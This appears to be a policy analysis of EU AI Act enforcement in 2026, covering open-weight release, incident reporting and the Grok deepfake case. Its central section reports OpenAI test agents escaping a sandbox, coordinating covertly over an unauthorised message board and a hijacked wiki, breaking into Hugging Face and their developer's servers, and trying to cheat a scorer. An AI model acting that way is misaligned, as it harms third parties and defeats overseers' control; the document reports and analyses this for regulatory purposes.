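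A delegated act could respond better by adding benchmarks, which Article 51(3) expressly allows. The Commission would have to specify how much run-time compute a model may use in each test. Otherwise a strong model could score badly because it was given too little, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the benchmark exercise by Hobbhahn and colleagues.

The Commission can also designate individual models under Article 51(1)(b), and it could explain in the guidelines when strong results at run time would lead it to do so. The Code cannot bring a model into the systemic-risk class, but a revised safety chapter could require providers of models already in that class to test them with as much run-time compute as a determined user could afford.

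### Weights that cannot be recalled

Delays in updating the rules do more damage when a model's weights are already public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes open-weight release as irreversible. Users can remove a model's safeguards at little cost by training it further, and can weaken them by accident when training it for a harmless purpose. Licences offer limited protection. The paper cites allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

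They also point out that the Code's drafters recognised how hard it is to monitor open-weight models. The Code therefore encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. This is sensible because a provider with an API can add a new filter when the rules change, but the provider of an open-weight model can add one only to the next version.

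The lag between closed and open models gives regulators some warning. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model, the Commission would have roughly that long to act before people could download a model with a similar ability. New guidelines could be ready in three months. A delegated act could also be in time if the Commission drafted it quickly. If the AI Office revised the Code only every two years, a revision could come too late even with a 22-month gap.

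Run-time compute makes the problem worse, because a downloaded model can become more capable without any change to its weights as chips get cheaper and developers write better software for AI agents. A provider that tests its model only with the methods available on release day may therefore underestimate what people will do with it a year later. The provider needs to allow a safety margin, which can be smaller if it can still withdraw the model.

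Özcan and colleagues propose that developers decide how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety, and give full access only when there is good evidence that they can control the risks. They acknowledge that open models benefit research and innovation, and that no widespread catastrophic misuse had occurred when they wrote. Their main complaint is that there is no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

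The Code only partly solves this, because each signatory defines the risk limits it must compare its models with before release. A revised Code could set common limits, but they would not bind Meta and Moonshot. Article 55 still applies to any systemic-risk model those companies release, so the Commission can challenge their safeguards case by case. To impose the same detailed release test on every provider, the Commission would have to find the Code inadequate and write common rules, or ask Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

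## The break-in by OpenAI agents and the AI Office's first months of enforcement

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which are programs that use tools and work through a task in many steps. The agents ran in a closed environment that should have had no internet access, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI had not told them to do this, and its staff did not notice for several days, as Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026).

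OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that OpenAI ran without its usual safeguards to test its full abilities. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day and the public the next.

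METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that agents in separate test environments had used a shared message board, which OpenAI had not authorised, to coordinate the attack. According to the summary in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to cheat within four hours and spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

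OpenAI had earlier warnings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It shut the server down, tightened some controls and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

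### Whether and when OpenAI had to report

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It does not require the provider to warn the victim.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to property or the environment, and other grave events, whether a model causes them directly or indirectly. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks.

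The break-in is best described as a cybersecurity breach. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that no customer data was stolen. OpenAI could object that the Commission had attacks on models in mind, whereas here the models were the attackers. But agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and, by Constantin's account, reading 956 stored secrets. If those computers count as the models' physical infrastructure, this was a serious breach even if the term covers only attacks on models.

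Providers have little other guidance on what to report. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems but not reports under Article 55. The Commission has also published a reporting template for systemic-risk models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

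The Code of Practice has firmer deadlines than the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives them as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. If the five days run from when a provider learns that its model was involved, the due date depends on which event counts as the incident:

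| What OpenAI learned | When | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were reaching the internet | About 26 May | About 31 May |
| Agents were scanning its internal network | 27 June | 2 July |
| Agents had taken over an internal server | 5 July | 10 July |
| Agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 25 July |

The last date is the easiest to defend, because by then the breach was plainly serious. The third is the most awkward for OpenAI, because if the takeover of its own server was a serious breach, a report to the AI Office was due the day before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could answer that a takeover confined to one server in a research environment was not serious, and that the managers responsible did not yet understand what the agents were doing. Even with a report, the AI Office could not have ordered a halt, because its powers began on 2 August.

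The timing also makes a fine for late reporting unlikely. The reporting duty already applied in July, but the Commission has said that it will fine providers who are "not fully compliant" from 2 August. It could fine OpenAI for a report still missing on that date, but would find it much harder to punish one filed a few days late in July, especially as the AI Office had promised signatories leniency in the Code's first year.

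Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act.

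Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI published its blog post a day after it made the connection. A report could have reached Brussels after the post and still met the five-day deadline. Only the date of the notification would show whether Benifei was right about the order of events. If he was, the rules are partly at fault, because they allow a company to tell the public before the regulator.

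### Incidents without measurable harm

A second case shows a gap in the definition. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI has filed an incident report with the Commission, but Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew of the incident weeks before they spoke about it.

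The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown that they did measurable harm, so The Next Web sees no obvious deadline for such a report. Regulators still have good reason to want to know about agents that secretly communicate for two months, because the next group might do damage.

American state laws have a similar weakness. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the four categories of incident in those laws require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An authority would often need the report to find out whether an event meets these conditions.

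The EU definition is broader, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if it injures nobody. Arnold and Llerena would go further by basing the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change what the authorities know about a risk. They suggest a short notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem. Their test would cover the wiki, though a company would have to guess what the authorities did not yet know. A list of reportable behaviour, such as escaping a test environment, would be easier to apply.

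### Models that never leave the company

Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European policy think tank cep, cites Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and finds no clear reporting duty in this case. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and these agents escaped by accident.

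The objection is easiest to avoid in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI stresses that these agents lacked the safeguards of the commercial version. Under the Commission's guidelines, though, a model remains the same model throughout its development, release and use, so switching off its filters does not create a new one. The exclusion for testing before release would not help OpenAI if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

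The research model is a harder case because it depends on paragraph 53 of the guidelines, under which internal use can count as placing a model on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. She considers the question especially important when AI systems help to create their own successors.

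Whether paragraph 53 covers a model depends on what the company does with it:

| Internal use of an unreleased model | Does paragraph 53 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions behind the scenes | Yes, the service depends on it |
| Ranking job applicants in the EU | Yes, it affects their rights |
| Writing most of the code for a commercial product | Probably |
| Training or improving the next commercial model | Arguable |
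| Taking a cybersecurity test as a research prototype | Probably not |

The Commission could argue that OpenAI's tests were essential to its products because it uses the results to design safeguards. But almost any research at an AI company serves its products in some way, so this reading would leave little of the exclusion for research. The other condition does not fit well either. The agents used the login credentials of Hugging Face users, some of whom may live in the EU, and this could have affected their rights. But nobody was using the model for a process that concerned those people. If an accident were enough to bring a model under the Act, its developer could not know beforehand whether it had any duties.

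The same prototype could still be covered because of other work. For instance, it might be essential to a service if OpenAI also used it to write software for ChatGPT. The AI Office would have to find out what else the model did, which it cannot learn from the test alone.

Another argument relies on the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle. On 19 July a different unreleased model attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says it belongs to the same family as its next model, Astra, but is a distinct model with different later training. If both came from the same main training run, the Commission could treat them as one model, which would be on the market once OpenAI released Astra. That would be a bold reading, and it would hardly oblige OpenAI to report in July, before the release.

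The Commission can also avoid the question. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. If OpenAI's research environment held the weights of a released model, or systems that gave access to them, the Commission could examine the environment's security regardless of which model did the damage. This seems a sounder basis for enforcement than a strained reading of paragraph 53.

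It would still leave the most capable models with the fewest duties. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. They recommend periodic reports on unreleased models. The EU could most securely require these reports by amending the Act, because the Commission's guidelines cannot override Article 2(8).

### The powers in force since August

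The Commission has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It says it will use them in stages and in proportion to the problem, starting with informal cooperation.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and answers. It might ask OpenAI for its records of the 27 June alert and ask why its staff let the test continue. Refusing a request can by itself lead to a fine, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), and so can supplying incomplete information.

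Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the provider complies when the documents are not enough to tell. It can appoint independent experts and require access through an API or by other technical means. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it could repeat the cybersecurity test without the safeguards and compare the result with OpenAI's own risk assessment.

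Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, for example by properly isolating its test environment. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also removes the model from those who already have it.

**Fines.** For a provider with worldwide annual turnover T, Article 101 sets the maximum at the higher of two amounts:

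Maximum fine = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the percentage applies:

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |

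The maximum fine is therefore a far greater threat to a small provider. For most other breaches of the Act, Article 99 caps a small company's fine at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule for model providers. Small providers have to rely on the Commission's duty to set a proportionate fine that reflects the gravity and length of the breach.

Recall would have done nothing about the research model, because there was no product to recall, even though it sounds like the strongest of these powers. OpenAI voluntarily stopped training and running that model on 25 July. Recall is also of little use against open weights. Perrigo reports that observers widely put open models three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack.

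### From the first requests to November

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says they are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He infers from them that the AI Office now expects providers to have classified their models, written their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

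Henna Virkkunen of the Commission told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies that received them.

The AI Office can also receive information through a complaint tool open to any person or company, a channel for downstream providers and a confidential whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three for incidents inside a company. Downstream providers could not have seen OpenAI's test environment, but OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from May onwards. An employee who thought the test should stop could now tell the AI Office directly, although protection against dismissal may not cover staff in the United States.

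The Commission's public statements became sharper in September. Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in public when discussing particular incidents.

On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In the Anthropic incident, a recent model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later. Legal experts who spoke to Euronews disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

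*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute on 24 November, still reported questions to the two companies and calls from civil society groups for EU leaders to support full enforcement. On 16 November, the AI Office told the Act's advisory forum about its enforcement work and presented a review of recent incidents and the automation of AI research. When the newsletter was published, no fine or recall of a general-purpose model had become public.

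Critics such as Benifei want the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Virkkunen replies that the Office has started to enforce the rules and is ready to take "all necessary steps". The Commission sent its first requests 34 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but only 22 days after gaining the power to do so, which is reasonably quick. Its record in the autumn is easier to criticise, because by late November it had held its powers for almost four months and the public had seen little beyond questions and warnings. However, a provider can challenge a fine in court, and a case relying on a disputed reading of paragraph 53 would be risky without a full record of the facts.

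### Staff, experts and national authorities

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, not counting the rest of the Office. About 33 models were above the systemic-risk threshold a year earlier, so the unit had at best about one person per model.

METR's investigation covered one week of one incident and took 18 person-days, if all three investigators worked on all six days. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An equally brief look at each would take 792 person-days, or 22 working days for the unit's 36 staff. The unit could manage that over a year, but it also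 has to test models.

A thorough investigation would take far longer. OpenAI assigned teams from across the company, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and reviewed millions of records of its models' work. The AI Office cannot match this, so it must rely partly on what the company finds. The Office's power to punish false or incomplete answers is therefore as important as the size of its staff.

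The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can add to that capacity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. But it is better placed to interpret warning signs than to discover them inside a company, and it had no obvious way to learn about OpenAI's test in time.

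The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation, and it can bring in outside evaluators. In July 2025 the Commission expected these evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first and offered to develop a common approach. The METR investigation also shows why access matters. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that OpenAI set the investigation's scope as 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and June, which matter most in deciding when OpenAI should have acted.

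OpenAI also redacted parts of the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. If the Commission appointed experts under Article 92, they would have a legal right of access, and the company would not set the dates of their investigation.

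Foreign governments could help too. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed suitable agreements. They suggest that American authorities could learn from reports to the AI Office and from the UK's AI Security Institute. Information from foreign governments would be just as useful to the EU, since OpenAI's staff and computers are mostly outside it.

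By March 2026, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact for the AI Act, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. The deadline had been 2 August 2025. The AI Office can still investigate OpenAI, because the Commission alone enforces Chapter V. But Article 55 provides for reports to national authorities where appropriate, and a provider might not have known whom to contact in the other 19 countries. The delay matters more for companies that build on these models, because national authorities supervise most of their systems.

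## Grok's sexualised images and the monitoring of social effects

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned the social network X when this case began. Grok has its own app and website, as well as a public account on X. Users there could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs or to pose them sexually. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

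Grok had few safeguards against generating sexualised images. Its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, and a week later said Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Those limits did not apply to Grok's app or website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com.

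### Who noticed and who counted

The images were public, so people could notice them without special access. Women found altered pictures of themselves on X and protested there, while outside researchers started counting. In early January, Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. The figure is more likely to be an hourly rate, because later estimates were about 30 times higher than 6,700 a day and close to the 160,000 a day that Grok would have posted at 6,700 an hour.

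Two larger counts followed, from Conger and colleagues and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women and children, including people in underwear or swimwear |
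| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The New York Times team used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled the result up to about 4.6 million images. It found 101 sexualised images of children, which gives:

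(101 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Because the estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle therefore overstates the finding by writing of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. That number is a middle estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the pictures, such as a child's selfie altered to show her in a bikini, may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. CCDH also did not examine the prompts or original photographs, so it could not establish consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. These problems do not change the estimate's order of magnitude.

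On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that people could open some images by direct link even after X had removed the posts.

### The case under the Digital Services Act

The EU used the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services every year. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a separate risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

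By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The Commission regarded switching it off in the EU as a last resort, according to Bluewin's *EU investigates Musk's X over sexualized AI images*. The DSA is poorly suited to removing individual images because it governs a platform's processes. A Commission representative told members of the European Parliament that the quickest way to get an image removed is an order from a national authority, which a platform can carry out within hours (IAPP, *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*).

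X could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but more than ten months later the Commission had not reached a decision. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X had no right to leave it out. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to omit a chatbot from their reports.

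### The ban from 2 December 2026

The Commission confirmed in March 2026 that the AI Act did not yet prohibit such systems, including apps that generate images of child sexual abuse, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). Lawmakers then used the Digital Omnibus to add a ban to Article 5. The digital rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibited practices.

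Since 2 December, the EU has prohibited anyone from offering an AI system designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

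The new rule's wording would not cover everything that Grok posted. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes the test as whether an image shows a person's intimate areas or sexually explicit acts. An image of a woman in a bikini may well fall outside the rule, but both counts include such images, so nobody knows how many of the millions of images would have been illegal under it.

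The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so most of the X users who asked Grok for the images would probably answer only to national criminal law. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) therefore describes the ban too broadly when it says that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for nudification.

Who enforces the ban depends on who runs the system. Köver explains that national authorities generally supervise it, but Orrick points out that the AI Office alone is responsible when a system runs on its provider's own model or inside a very large platform. Grok on X meets both conditions. Small "nudify" websites usually meet neither, so national authorities supervise them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium,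 Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began.

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old one. Her doubt is reasonable for Grok on X, but the ban also applies to small websites with a few hundred thousand visitors, which the DSA's risk duties do not cover.

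### What the rules on general-purpose models contributed

Chapter V played no visible part in the response. The Commission could not enforce it until seven months after the images spread. It is also unclear whether the model that generated the images was in the systemic-risk class, since a chatbot can pass a request to a separate image generator trained with much less compute.

If the model was in that class, xAI arguably had to report a serious incident to the AI Office, because the images infringed people's rights to privacy and data protection. The images were already visible to users of X, so the AI Office did not need the report to find out about them.

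Under Recital 118, when a model is embedded in a very large platform, authorities should presume that the DSA's risk rules satisfy the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. But X had left Grok out of its DSA reports, so xAI could have relied on this presumption even though nobody had assessed Grok's risks under the DSA.

### Harm to society in the Act and in the Code

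Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The rest of the definition, quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), requires the risk to have "a significant impact on the Union market" because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Lost jobs, distorted elections and emotional dependence on chatbots could all fit this definition.

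The Code of Practice is narrower where it is firm. Its signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over the model
- cyber offences
- harmful manipulation

For all other risks, a provider draws up its own list and decides which are systemic for its model. An appendix suggests examples, including risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, as well as non-consensual intimate images. xAI signed this chapter, so it had been alerted to the subject months before the Grok images appeared, but the Code left the company to decide how seriously to take it.

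An assessment looks ahead. After release, the main way for the AI Office to learn of harm from the provider is a serious-incident report, and that works badly for gradual effects:

| Effect | Among the Code's four risks? | When it would become a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of real people | No | Arguably at once, as a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Fewer jobs for junior translators | No | Probably never |
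| Slightly slanted answers to voters | Only if they amount to harmful manipulation | Only if they breach a specific right |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Only if the model manipulates the user | When a user dies or suffers serious harm to health |

An incident has a date, a victim and some link to a particular model. Suppose translation agencies hire 5% fewer juniors each year for four years. Junior hiring would fall by nearly a fifth, but no agency would have broken a law, the harm would have no particular date, and the agencies may use six different models. Each of the six providers could truthfully tell the AI Office that it had nothing to report. Emotional dependence becomes reportable only in the most severe cases, after milder ones have gone uncounted for years.

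The DSA shows that a law can deal with gradual harm without waiting for an incident. In November 2026 the Commission objected, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations, which builds up over many hours of ordinary use. It could do so because TikTok must assess and reduce the risk. Article 55 of the AI Act places a similar duty on providers of systemic-risk models, but assessing a gradual effect requires data on how people use the model.

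### Counting a model's reach

Under Annex XIII of the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can consider this, along with the number of registered end-users, when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre had outside experts examine reach as a measure in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, one of six studies it released together in October 2025.

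Registration is a sensible measure for a model that a company sells through its own API, because the provider has a list of accounts and can count the European businesses on it. Even then, one account may belong to a student and another to a bank with 50,000 staff.

Nobody has to register to use an open-weight model. Hugging Face can count downloads, but one company's build system may fetch the same file every night, while another company downloads it once and serves a million people. Ten thousand downloads could mean 30 businesses or 10,000. Download counts also leave out copies of the weights that people pass to one another. The threshold in Annex XIII could therefore exclude the most widely used open model in Europe but include a modest API.

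The users of models inside products are just as hard to count. If the Dutch software house in the earlier example sells its CV sorter to 500 employers, and each receives 400 applications a year, the model affects 200,000 applications a year, but the model's provider has only one registered business user. Likewise, few of Cursor's users can have known at first that they were relying on Kimi K2.5. A product that sends each question to the most suitable of several models creates the opposite error, because the same user can be counted once for each model.

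Even an accurate count of Grok's users would leave out many of the people it harmed, because they had never used it and had only posted a photograph.

For models that companies run as a service, the volume of text or images produced would be a better guide than registrations, since providers or cloud platforms must already measure it to bill customers. For downloaded weights, the AI Office would have to ask companies which models they use in their products. This would give only a rough figure, but it would be enough to distinguish a model with ten thousand users from one with ten million.

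### Six places to look for evidence

The AI Office does not have to depend on incident reports. Other sources already exist, with different owners and different blind spots.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' usage reports | What people ask a model to do, and how often | What happens to them afterwards; uses that embarrass the provider | The provider |
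| Researchers' data access under the DSA | How content spreads on very large platforms | Private chats elsewhere; models in other products | The platform holds the data; regulators can enforce access |
| Incident databases | Which kinds of harm have reached the news | Gradual and unreported harm | The body that runs the database |
| Surveys | Who uses AI and how they say it affects them | Uses people forget, hide or do not know about | Statistical offices and pollsters |
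| Independent tests | What a model will do when asked | How often real users ask | The tester, if the provider allows access |
| An EU observatory | Long-term trends across countries and industries | Anything companies keep to themselves | The Commission |

Providers have the richest data. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies in which software sorted large numbers of conversations by subject, without staff having to read them. Such a study can show that many people ask a chatbot for emotional support, but not whether they have stopped seeing their friends. The company also chooses the categories and the publication date. xAI had strong reasons not to write a report on the first week of January 2026, though one would have been very valuable.

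The DSA gives researchers a legal right to request public data from very large platforms, and those vetted by a national authority can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The value of this right depends on enforcement. The investigation of X that the Commission opened in 2023 covered researchers' access to data, among other subjects (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). In late 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to provide this access. X is contesting the fine in court with support from the US government, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

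The New York Times got its totals for Grok from Tweet Binder, a commercial analytics company. X sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data on hate speech. The court dismissed the case, but a small research group would still hesitate to collect similar data. These methods also don't capture what people made privately in Grok's app.

The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for the Grok case, both dated 23 January, the day after the New York Times published its findings. One of them, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes CCDH's three million sexualised images as non-consensual, which CCDH had not established. A regulator could use such a database to see what kinds of harm recur, but it should not treat the number of entries as a rate, and it would rarely get an early warning from the database.

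Surveys are slower but cover people on whom no provider has data, including those who do not use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, already asks businesses every year whether they use AI. It could add questions about hiring or dependence on AI and repeat them for a decade. But respondents often won't know which model their software uses.

Independent tests are good at catching failed safeguards. A tester who sent Grok 100 photographs in December 2025 would have discovered the failure in an afternoon, but could not have predicted that Grok would generate millions of images, because the scale depended on Musk's post and the public reply function. A volunteer who tests whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material may also commit a crime, because the ban on generating it has very narrow exceptions, such as for law enforcement.

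At EU level, the Joint Research Centre runs AI Watch, which publishes research on how AI is developing and spreading in Europe. In October 2025 the Commission announced an AI Observatory, with indicators of AI's effects on particular industries. These are useful for questions about work, where the evidence is mostly statistical, but neither has a legal right to a provider's usage data. The AI Office can demand information, but only to check compliance or assess a systemic risk, so it cannot collect data solely for social research.

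### The case for more monitoring, and the objections

The Grok case was easy to observe because the harm was visible, the posts were public and a sudden jump in the numbers pointed to the cause. Regulators still took weeks to open a case and most of a year to write a ban, so they will do far worse with an effect that grows by a few per cent a year in private conversations. Gradual effects also need a baseline recorded at the time, because nobody in 2030 can go back and measure how attached teenagers were to chatbots in 2026.

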